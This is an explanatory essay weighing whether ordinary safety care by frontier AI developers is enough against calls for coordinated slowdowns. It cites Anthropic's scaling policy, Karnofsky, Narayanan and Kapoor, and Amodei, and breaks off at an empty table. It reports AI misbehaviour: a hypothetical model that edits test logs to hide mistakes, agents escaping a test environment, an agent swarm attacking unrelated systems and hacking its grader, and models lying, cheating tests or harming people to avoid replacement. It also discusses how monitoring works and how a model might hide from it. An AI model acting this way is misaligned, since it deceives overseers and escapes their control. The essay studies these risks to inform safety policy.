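# Whether ordinary care by AI developers is enough, and how much international cooperation safety would take

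## The question and the background it needs

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time. As of December 2026, they include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many researchers, including many who work at these companies, think a sufficiently capable AI system could escape human control, with disastrous results. They disagree about what it would take to prevent that. Some expect that a company that does its safety work conscientiously will probably produce AI that behaves well. Others think the danger is too large, or the competition too close, for any company to handle alone, and want developers and governments to slow AI development together. Some go further and want the United States and China to enforce a halt.

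Arguments about whether ordinary care is enough tend to mix up three questions. The first is a forecast of how likely things are to go well if developers are careful. The second is a value judgement about what chance of disaster is acceptable, which computer science cannot settle. The third is a question of politics and engineering about how much cooperation it would take to reduce the risk people expect to a level they would accept.

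People can combine answers to these questions in almost any way, so you can't infer what someone wants done about AI from how worried they are. Suppose two people agree that careful development leaves a 5% chance of catastrophe (the figures here are invented). One would go ahead because of the diseases that advanced AI might cure. The other wants the chance to be far lower, in line with what regulators demand of a nuclear power station. They disagree only about how much risk is acceptable. A third person might put the chance at 30% and still oppose an international halt, because they expect it to fail or to give too much power to whoever enforces it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, also holds a mixed view. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would restrain AI development quite a lot,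 and he wants people to try hard to make restraint possible. But he accepts that the drawbacks of the forms of restraint actually on offer could outweigh their benefits, even while significant risk remains.

### Terms

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The model produces answers or actions, a scoring process rates them, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it does) to make high-scoring results more likely. Misalignment means that the trained model pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Faulty scoring can cause this if the model learns to produce work that only looks right to its assessors. A model might also score well throughout training for reasons that stop applying afterwards, for instance because it behaves well only when it expects someone to check. This is hard to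 test for, because such a model would also do well on the tests.

Most of this debate is about AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems gain control that humans cannot win back. "Loss of control" is a wider term. ASIS, an association of security professionals, describes it in a summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report as at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control, when regaining control may be very expensive or impossible. Nothing resembling a takeover has happened, but small, recoverable losses of control have. For example, Axios described in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) how OpenAI's own agents escaped from a locked test environment in July 2026.

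Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It matters to the argument because much of present safety practice depends on people being able to look at what an AI system did and judge whether it was good.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that by May the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase. In one recurring test, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. People still chose the problems and judged which results to trust, and Anthropic wrote that full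 recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. Even without it, any speedup from AI leaves a company that finds a problem in one model with less time before somebody builds the next one.

The safety tax is the time, money or performance a developer gives up to make a system safer. Lead time is the period a developer or coalition can spend on safety before a less careful rival catches up. Any delay for the sake of safety uses up lead time. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan for a responsible company that is ahead of its competitors, shows why the size of the tax matters. If the tax is small, the leader can give its safe methods away and competitors will use them. If it stays large, competitors who are racing hard will reject those methods, and a leader who keeps using them may be overtaken.

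Developers or governments might jointly pace AI development or halt it. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. A halt means stopping the development of more capable AI until developers meet agreed conditions.

### What ordinary care consists of in 2026

Ordinary care, or moderate prudence, is the safety work that a conscientious AI company does without outside compulsion and without giving up its place in the market. This work is now fairly standard and centers on a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it intends to do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research group on AI governance. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives a consistent figure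 of at least 12 companies and records that the number more than doubled during 2025. The line between voluntary and required work has blurred a little, because lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these frameworks in their own rules.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a useful example because it is the oldest of the frameworks and because Anthropic is rather frank about what it will not promise. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, is organised around four capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which Anthropic thinks a model needs stronger precautions.

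| Threshold | What would cross it | What Anthropic plans to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such weapons | Keep up filters on requests and answers, access controls, rewards for outsiders who find holes, and security measures |
| New chemical and biological weapons | The model can stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | Extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and brief policymakers on the worst threats |
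| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and enough capacity for subterfuge that serious sabotage is plausible | Report on the systems' abilities and tendencies, on monitoring and on the overall risk |
| Automated research | AI can replace, or dramatically speed up, large teams of top researchers | Log and analyse all critical development work, assess alignment systematically, attempt unusually strong security, and submit reports to outside review |

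Anthropic's automated research threshold is the one closest to recursive self-improvement. The company would treat it as crossed if its models could replace its entire research staff at a cost within a factor of five of the human cost. It would also treat it as crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, so that one year brought two years' progress, provided that automation plausibly explained much of the doubling and the trend looked set to accelerate further. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows 9-fold, and a year at double speed would bring 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it reworked the definition in April 2026 and again in July.

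The everyday work starts with testing before release. Staff and outside specialists try to get a new model to do the dangerous things on the list and look for signs that it deceives or sabotages. Anthropic publishes the findings for each release in a document called a system card.

Once a model is in use, the company watches it. Anthropic (2026) sets out four layers on its policy page, in plans that date from October 2024:

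- controls on which users get which safeguards
- classifiers, which are AI models that read requests and answers as they pass and block dangerous ones
- slower checks afterwards, in which a cheap model might scan everything and pass anything suspicious to a better one
- a rapid response to jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get round a model's safeguards

The same plans cover security for model weights. Anyone who steals the weights has the model and can remove its safeguards. Anthropic planned to require several people to authorise access, grant access only temporarily and for a stated reason, and plant fake weights as bait for intruders. Good security also protects a developer's lead, because a rival who steals the leading model has caught up.

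Developers also release models in stages, first to a few trusted users and then to everyone. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Axios noted that the company had not released the model at that point. Anthropic reported that an early version, used in a programme called Project Glasswing, found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks.

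Finally, Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which describes one model, a risk report has to assess the overall danger from the company's models and explain why the benefits justify it. It covers models that only staff use if they pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. At least 200 employees see the full text. Outside review is compulsory when a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits so much that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusions. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, can also require a review of all or part of a report, though that review may stay private. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether to go ahead, and the board normally learns of the decision afterwards. The board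 must approve in advance if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous too.

Much of this is real discipline, and some of it costs money. But Anthropic deliberately limited what the policy commits it to when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever anyone else did. The current version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it believes the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. The company says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It expects to meet that standard anyway for known weapons and for misalignment in present systems. For automated research, it expects to lead the industry in safety practice but does not guarantee that this will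 be safe enough.

### A company with a three-month lead

In a hypothetical case, a company has a new model about three months ahead of its rivals' models, and its researchers already use it every day. During testing before release, a monitoring system flags six of several thousand runs because the model edited a log that the testers rely on, each time hiding a mistake. There may be a mundane explanation, such as training having taught the model to tidy files. A more alarming possibility is that the model conceals things when it expects scrutiny. More tests would change how likely each explanation seems, but they may never settle which is right, particularly if the model can tell when it is being tested.

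The company could release on schedule and watch the model more closely, which would barely reduce its lead. It could also postpone the release but keep using the model internally. That would protect the public from some harms but do little about the alarming explanation. Anthropic expects sabotage by misaligned AI to be a danger first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence about its own safety. To deal with that, the company would have to restrict internal use or stop work on the next model, and either would reduce its lead.

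Carlsmith calls it "burning a lead" when a company slows down on its own and uses the time for safety without falling behind. If it takes four weeks to find out what caused the edits, five to retrain the model and four to test it again, those thirteen weeks use up the entire three-month lead and leave no time to fix a different problem in the retrained model. The company's estimate of its lead may also be wrong, since rivals do not publish how far along they are.

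*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* sets out a plan for a company with a lead of one to twelve months. The company would normally pause fairly late, once its models are capable enough in principle to take over safety research and the further development of AI. Each week of pause then produces more safety work, because the AI systems do much of it. The company would use most of its lead at that point and keep some in reserve. On this reasoning, if it spent three months on six odd log edits, it might not have those months later, when they would be more useful. This assumes that the models remain controllable until then, which the log edits give some reason to question.

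The company could also keep its model on hold after the three months end. Carlsmith calls this "dropping out of the race". A company might do it because it refuses to cause a catastrophe itself even if someone else will, or because it hopes to set an example, and its staff could work on safety research for everyone to use. The rivals who stay in the race would still pose the original danger. The *Distillation*, which calls this option "self immolation", considers it quite unlikely in practice because chief executives will push to stay ahead. It also suggests that, in hindsight, dropping out may turn out to have been the obviously right thing to do.

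Or the company can show the six log edits to the government and its competitors and ask them to slow down as well. If they all agree, the three-month limit disappears, because competitors would no longer be catching up. But the company would have to persuade them with evidence that its own staff don't find fully convincing.

Real companies have faced milder versions of this choice. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would slow the development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. *What's the short timeline plan?*, a post by a researcher at the safety organisation Apollo Research, assumes almost the same constraint, a company that will follow a safety plan but accept no more than three months' delay. Anthropic has committed in writing to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model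 past the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The policy does not define "soon" or "significant", so a rival three months behind could easily count as one that will soon have such a model, and the commitment would then not apply. Anthropic says that it would still strongly consider pausing, but the policy would not require it to.

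Views on this question fall roughly into three camps. In the first, Holden Karnofsky, in *Success without dignity*, thinks fairly moderate investment in safety could be enough, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues from quite different premises for relying on ordinary measures. The second camp wants developers to slow down together, and includes the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who in September 2026 called for a slowdown. That July, more than 1,200 AI company employees had asked the US government to help build the means of slowing down (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In the third, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, wants an international halt, and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence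 until 2040.

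## The case that ordinary care gives good odds

People who think ordinary measures could be enough give two quite different arguments. Holden Karnofsky thinks AI might take over the world, perhaps soon, but that fairly modest precautions plus some luck could prevent it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will gain the power to take over, because people and institutions decide how much power to give it. The arguments share few premises, so evidence against one may not weaken the other.

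### Success without dignity

Karnofsky published *Success without dignity* in March 2023 as a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks humanity is nearly certain to lose control of AI on its present course. Karnofsky imagines a "minimal-dignity" future, in which the groups that study catastrophic misalignment gain no more people or influence and make no very surprising discoveries. He thinks humanity would still have a better than 10% chance of avoiding AI takeover. Those odds aren't comforting, and he doesn't present them as a reason to relax, but his scenario assumes less care than the world takes now. Anthropic, for example, published the first safety framework in September 2023.

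He starts by placing the burden of proof on anyone who is sure AI will take over, because takeover is a fairly specific event. He has heard plausible arguments that it will happen, but none he finds decisive.

His own account begins with AI systems roughly as capable as people. These would come before superintelligence, and if they were safe they could do much of the work of making later systems safe. Karnofsky thinks aligning them might turn out to be easy, or might even take no effort at all. He also thinks it might be "fiendishly hard". He names four things it depends on:

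- How accurate the feedback is. Training becomes more dangerous the more a model can gain by deceiving or manipulating its assessors. Companies have commercial reasons to want accurate scores. They could get them by breaking tasks into parts that people can check, or by having AI systems criticise each other's work.
- What lesson the model takes from the feedback. A model that has learned from vast amounts of human writing has probably picked up the idea of doing what a supervisor hopes for. It has picked up the idea of fooling the supervisor too, but that may be hard to pull off under even basic audits, so training may favour the honest version.
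- Whether training scores results or steps. A model that works unsupervised for a long time and gets a score at the end has room to cheat. A model that needs approval for each step has less.
- Whether capable AI tends to form ambitious goals of its own. Karnofsky considered this an open question, and noted that current methods weren't clearly set up to produce single-minded maximisers.

In 2023 he thought the situation was fairly favourable, because the best models got nearly all their training from predicting text and very little from reinforcement learning, which uses a score to reward or penalise what the model does. He guessed that the situation would get worse.

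He then lists countermeasures that need no new breakthrough. A company could train AI "watchdogs" to argue as strongly as they can that another AI is dangerous. People would investigate a random sample of those claims in depth, and training would reward the watchdogs for criticisms that held up. The company could also search hard for situations in which a model misbehaves and train the misbehaviour away. Or it could find something in the model's internal computations that tracks dishonesty and penalise that. Penalising internal signs could teach the model to hide them, but Karnofsky thinks a merely human-level system may not be able to. He admits that it is easy to think of ways each of these measures could fail.

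Even if the first human-level systems are safe, somebody else may build more capable and less safe ones. Karnofsky calls this the deployment problem. But by then the world would have a large supply of AI labour for safety research, assessing threats and enforcing standards. The same labour would speed up the building of more dangerous AI, but he doesn't think safety research has to keep up for long. It might produce one cheap alignment method that works at any level of capability, or a demonstration of danger so convincing that governments impose strict monitoring. Or AI systems might get so good at finding and patching security holes that people could contain even very capable AI. Any of these could leave misaligned systems heavily outnumbered.

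Karnofsky expects all of this to look like a "dumpster fire" from close up. He predicts that companies will game the standards, some security will be bad, and reckless people will do frightening things even at the best companies. But he thinks most successful human ventures look like this from the inside, and gives the eradication of smallpox as an example. Safety efforts with many flaws may still prevent a disaster.

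### A playbook and a small safety tax

When people ask Karnofsky for a plan to avoid a catastrophe, he says he has a playbook instead. In a companion essay, he sorts the useful work into alignment research, standards and monitoring, AI companies that are both successful and careful, and information security. For each, he asks what a small improvement or a big success would do. A handful of very good security staff, for example, might make stealing a powerful model difficult and unreliable even for a state. A big success in alignment research would be a technique that is cheap and keeps working far beyond human ability. Unlike a plan, the playbook doesn't need any single item to succeed. Alignment may turn out to be moderately easy, in which case small efforts could decide the outcome.

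Karnofsky quotes a comment about the limits of standards from Carl Shulman, a researcher whose ideas he relies on heavily. If the effective computing power behind AI grows 4-fold a year, a developer who ignores the rules and has a sixteenth of everyone else's resources will be as dangerous in two years as the rest are now (4 × 4 = 16). Shulman still thinks a few extra months could matter a great deal, because researchers might use them to get alignment working.

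Karnofsky returned to the subject in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He now gave roughly even odds that things go well even if the world stays reckless, and argued that companies can get very large safety benefits for a very small safety tax. His model is farm animal welfare, which he funded as head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Campaigners there had more success asking companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs than they would have had seeking new laws. A few protesters would turn up, the company would dislike the publicity, and it would sign. Karnofsky guesses that companies have kept perhaps half of those pledges, maybe more. The method works only when the measure is cheap, so he wants people to invent cheap safety measures for AI. He thinks a leading company is well placed to prove that they are practical.

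Karnofsky also expects careful companies to win in most cases if they hold about 90% of the resources, since their AI systems could help detect and counter rogue ones. But by Shulman's arithmetic, at 4-fold growth a year, whoever holds the other 10% would reach the majority's present strength in about 19 months. The majority will have grown too, so Karnofsky's hope depends on whether the danger comes from an AI system's strength relative to its opponents or from its absolute strength. Effective defensive AI systems could keep a weaker rogue system in check, but they would do less to stop one that only needs to be capable enough to design a pandemic.

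Even so, when asked how well humanity is handling AI on a scale of 0 to 10, Karnofsky said probably close to 0. He would let people rush ahead with most technologies, but he thinks AI could amount to a second advanced species and that racing to build it is a really bad idea. He sees no way to reach low risk without government policy, because only common rules would get everyone out of the race. In the meantime, he wants companies to make the situation better, which he distinguishes from making it good.

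He also has an unusually large personal interest. His wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, and he joined the company in 2025. In 2023 he disclosed that she owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI, declined to say how much, and accepted that this might affect his views. In the interview he said that people would rightly not see him as neutral wherever he worked. His reasoning can be assessed on its merits, but "even odds" is a judgement with no calculation behind it, so it would be harder to notice if his interest had swayed it.

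### What could be wrong with it

Karnofsky lists three objections to his own view. AI might far surpass its supervisors before any safe human-level systems exist to help them. Human-level AI might have ambitious misaligned goals by default. Attack might be so much easier than defence that a few misaligned systems win even when outnumbered. He gives each objection a probability below 50%, but it could still be likely that at least one is right. If each had a 40% chance of being right, independently of the others (an invented figure), the chance that all three were wrong would be about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). That is compatible with his 2023 claim of more than 10%, especially as humanity might get lucky even if one of the objections is right. But it doesn't support even odds, so the figure he gave in 2025 must have some other basis.

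He also acknowledges that a misaligned AI's best strategy might be to do nothing hostile. If it is as helpful and honest as possible, people will give it more and more responsibility and make it more capable without being asked. His countermeasures mostly work by catching bad behaviour and correcting it, and a system that waited would show very little of it. Advocates of a halt add that nobody can test in advance how such a system would behave once it could actually win.

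One of his premises has already failed, because reinforcement learning now plays a much larger part in training than it did in 2023, as he feared it would. The argument therefore needs evidence that developers can keep models behaving as intended even after heavy reinforcement learning. Some alignment researchers think they have that evidence.

### Why some alignment researchers have become more hopeful

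Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, explains in *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, why the problem looks increasingly solvable to him. Early in 2025, new models trained heavily with reinforcement learning cheated on coding tests and lied often enough that he wrote a worried internal memo. By the end of the year he thought its worries had not held up. Newer models did much better in Anthropic's automated audits, where one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. He was most encouraged by how simple the fixes were. When models harmed people to avoid being replaced, his colleagues made some new training examples, prompts and scoring data, and the behaviour almost disappeared from their tests.

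This is good evidence for Karnofsky's claim that modest countermeasures can work on systems of about this level. But Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce. He thinks aligning a superintelligence is still an unsolved problem, but one that humans may not have to solve themselves. Researchers need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They should be able to check a human-level model's work because alignment research is their own field, and that model could then take over the harder problem. By the end of 2025, Claude was writing nearly all of his team's research code and reading most of the transcripts. Leike expects the remaining automation to come through many small improvements, which would let safeguards develop alongside the models.

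The weak point is work with no clear right answer, such as deciding which research idea deserves attention. His team spent much of 2025 on methods for supervising such work and made little progress, without really knowing why. He suggests working around the problem by letting models try many ideas, filtering the findings and asking for repeated replications of the best ones.

A reader replying to Leike's essay explains why that may not be enough. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. If copies of one model, or of a few closely related models, do most of the research, they will tend to make the same mistakes and overlook them in each other's work. People also can't pick out only the doubtful judgements to check, because a model makes dozens of them just in deciding what to plot or which result to flag. If this is right, it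 also counts against Karnofsky's watchdogs, which would probably be closely related to the systems they watch.

Other researchers agree about today's models but are less hopeful about the next ones. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for Anthropic staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that alignment has improved as models have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. If he is right, Leike's good results are weak evidence of how things will go when competition leaves hardly any time for alignment work.

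Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, goes further in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI to help them, and he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Karnofsky and Lifland give different advice, but neither thinks that careful companies alone can make the risk low. They disagree mainly about how much to expect from improving the odds within the race.

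### AI as Normal Technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI that this discussion assumes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in charge of them. They clarify in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that by "normal" they don't mean mundane or predictable.

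Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. Humans today have vastly more power than their distant ancestors, who had much the same brains, because they have better tools and knowledge. A capable AI system likewise has little power until someone connects it to bank accounts, factories or weapons. Much alignment research starts from the assumption that AI systems will have this power and aims to make them behave well, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop them from getting it.

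They think much of this already happens without deliberate effort, because organisations adopt technology slowly. A new method has to become a useful product, and then people have to change how they work. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit much from electricity, since they first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Safety concerns slow adoption further. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer during testing but didn't help spot cases early. Failures like this make hospitals cautious about the next tool.

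Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption protects people from misalignment because an AI system gets more access only after it has proved reliable. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as fast as possible breaks traffic laws or steals, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone lets it run a factory. A deceptive system might behave well until it has real power, but Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect its lies. They can also borrow ordinary safety methods from other fields, such as circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a limit, and the rule of "least privilege", which gives each user or program only the access its task needs.

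Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far surpass people at the skills that matter most for gaining power. They predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because they think skilled humans are already close to the limit of what anyone could achieve at these tasks. An AI that clearly beat the best human forecasters, rather than just matching them, would be evidence against this prediction. Karnofsky supported their view of persuasion when he told Wiblin that political campaigns put a lot of money and talent into changing votes and get tiny effects.

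Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that further evidence could show the risk was zero all along. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and more measurements settled the matter. Nuclear war is different, because further observation won't reveal that its risk was always zero. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that percentages for AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They would presumably say this of Karnofsky's even odds as well as of far more pessimistic figures.

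So they want governments to choose policies that help no matter who turns out to be right. They recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it, and would build it through better cybersecurity, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They oppose nonproliferation, which tries to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted developers. They expect it to fail as training gets cheaper and, until then, to leave the world relying on a few companies and models, so that one flaw could do damage everywhere. For careless companies, they favour the kind of regulation that made steamboats and meatpacking safer. The self-driving company Cruise, which was more aggressive than its competitor Waymo, fell behind partly because regulators took away its licence.

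### How the argument fared in 2026

The claim about slow adoption has held up fairly well in the wider economy. In May, the journalist Derek Thompson agreed in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI's effect on jobs so far looked normal. American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that seemed exposed to AI. In February, the Berkman Klein Center (2026) described a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that gives one reason for the slow adoption: AI agents' reliability has lagged behind their accuracy. They want developers to measure the two separately.

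AI companies are the large exception to slow adoption, and their adoption matters most for the risk of takeover. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code by May, and Anthropic didn't have to redesign any physical facilities first. *AI as Normal Technology* attributes the risks mainly to deployment rather than development, but an AI company deploys its models to develop the next ones. A model could therefore gain influence over its successors while hospitals and banks were still deciding whether to buy it.

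AI models acquire abilities that their developers didn't foresee, and Thompson, unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, thought this could justify extraordinary government action, including bans on selling products that are too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no equivalent, its basic techniques are widely known, and a hostile state can match the leading models within months. If restrictions delay the spread of a dangerous capability by only a few months, they say, governments should prepare for everyone to have it. For example, governments could help schools and hospitals find security flaws in their software and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

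*AI as Normal Technology* concedes that slow adoption is no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption also seems to be no protection against an AI system that gets out of its developer's control. When OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July, the escape didn't depend on anyone adopting them, and a more capable system that did this would be more like an attacker than like a product that needs customers. The paper also admits that governments have done little to build resilience, because it needs new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and the American government is bad at all of that. The paper's case depends on governments actually taking ordinary measures, so if they don't, it is less reassuring than its title suggests.

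By the summer, recursive self-improvement had become the main caveat to the argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He was not very worried about it. In a September note, he argued that handing individual tasks to AI is a long way from automating research. In his view, nobody knows how to specify the work between those tasks, and he expects people to keep doing it. This would keep progress from exploding and give people points at which to oversee the AI.

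But he added that "full" recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, could break this balance, and that regulating it would be better than limiting training compute. This is a shift from 2025, when he and Kapoor wanted regulators to focus on how people use AI and, apart from requiring transparency, to leave its development mostly alone.

The evidence on how close that point is is mixed. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes a study that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models improved as much on benchmarks in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Both figures are uncertain, as METR stressed, and Anthropic withheld the most useful evidence from the published version. If they are right, Anthropic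 is close to its own threshold for automated research. But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers flatly rejected research papers by leading AI agents. They see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones.

These findings are compatible. AI could double the speed of research by doing the checkable parts while people still supply the ideas, which would fit Narayanan's prediction. That would also halve the time available for safety work between model generations, which is a problem in Karnofsky's framework but not much of one in Narayanan's.

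*AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the essay it responds to, *AI as Normal Technology*, is popular mainly because people, including the critic himself, would like it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't an argument against the essay. The stronger objection is that the essay's reassurance doesn't extend to superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor think the concept is incoherent as people usually describe it, and they say they don't know what comes after the world they describe. That later period is the one that matters to someone who expects AI research to run itself within a few years.

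### What both arguments imply for the three-month lead

Karnofsky would see the hypothetical company's three-month lead as valuable. In his playbook, a lead of several months could allow a huge amount of automated safety research and threat assessment. The company could start with the easiest steps. Watchdog models could search the other several thousand test runs for log edits that the monitor missed, while staff tried to reproduce the six known cases and looked for signs of concealment inside the model. This might take a few weeks, and other companies could copy whatever worked. By his own reasoning, the six edits are also lucky, since a model following the patient strategy he fears would not have edited the log.

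If those steps don't settle what happened, he has no rule for when the company should stop. He concedes that a company can nearly always argue that it must stay ahead now to do good later. The company also can't safely rely on automated research to resolve the question, because the model doing the research would be the one under suspicion or one closely related to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's approach suggests a simpler first step. The company should remove the model's permission to edit the testers' log, which a model under test should never have had, and keep the records where the model can't reach them. Narayanan and Kapoor would also worry less about the company losing its lead. If rivals will match the model within months anyway, and being first doesn't bring decisive power, then the company would lose customers by delaying but wouldn't put humanity at risk. They can recommend waiting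 more easily than Karnofsky can, because they don't have to fear what a less careful company would do with the lead.

The company's researchers already use the model every day. They gave it access before they had evidence that it was trustworthy, without the gradual building of trust that *AI as Normal Technology* describes. To establish trust first, the company would now have to withdraw a tool its research depends on while its rivals kept using theirs.

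## The case for slowing down together

The hypothetical company would find it much easier to take the new model away from its researchers if its rivals had to do the same. That is the idea behind pacing, whose supporters think AI is now improving too fast for careful companies to keep it safe on their own.

### The employees' statement

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement addressed to the US government. Its website lists 1,171 signatories, slightly fewer than the press reported. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's vice-president for AI safety and alignment.

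The signatories say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might grow too fast for anyone to understand or control. Society may then need more time to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. But competition puts every company under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories think countries face the same pressure, so they ask the US government to support an international effort rather than just restrain American companies.

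The signatories want the technical and political means of slowing AI development to exist, but they don't ask for a slowdown or say when one should happen, so a person who thinks the present speed is fine could sign. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps create common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Each company might be willing to slow down if the others did, but it can't act on that while it has to guess what they want. Schulman would also like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

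The signatories know the technology well, and many of them probably own shares that would lose value if their employer fell behind. That makes their request more credible than a similar one from a company that was already behind. But a slowdown that held every developer back equally would leave today's leaders in the lead, so the signatories might not lose much from it.

### What changed Amodei's mind

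By September, Amodei wanted an actual slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives one of the two reasons as AI's drastically faster progress since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring its work. The swarm did little damage, but Amodei thinks a more capable one that was equally misaligned could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Other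 companies, including Anthropic, have had milder incidents, and he wants every frontier developer to act as if this one had happened to it.

He offers no calculation for the 6 to 12 months, but his argument depends on capabilities growing faster than developers can correct the misbehaviour, not on the exact date. At Anthropic, Leike saw fairly simple changes to training remove some alarming behaviour within months, which is a reason to doubt that premise. But the swarm attacked its targets after those improvements, at a company that also does a lot of safety work.

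Amodei now favours a slowdown, but when people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

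His plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order.

| Step | What it involves | Who has to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
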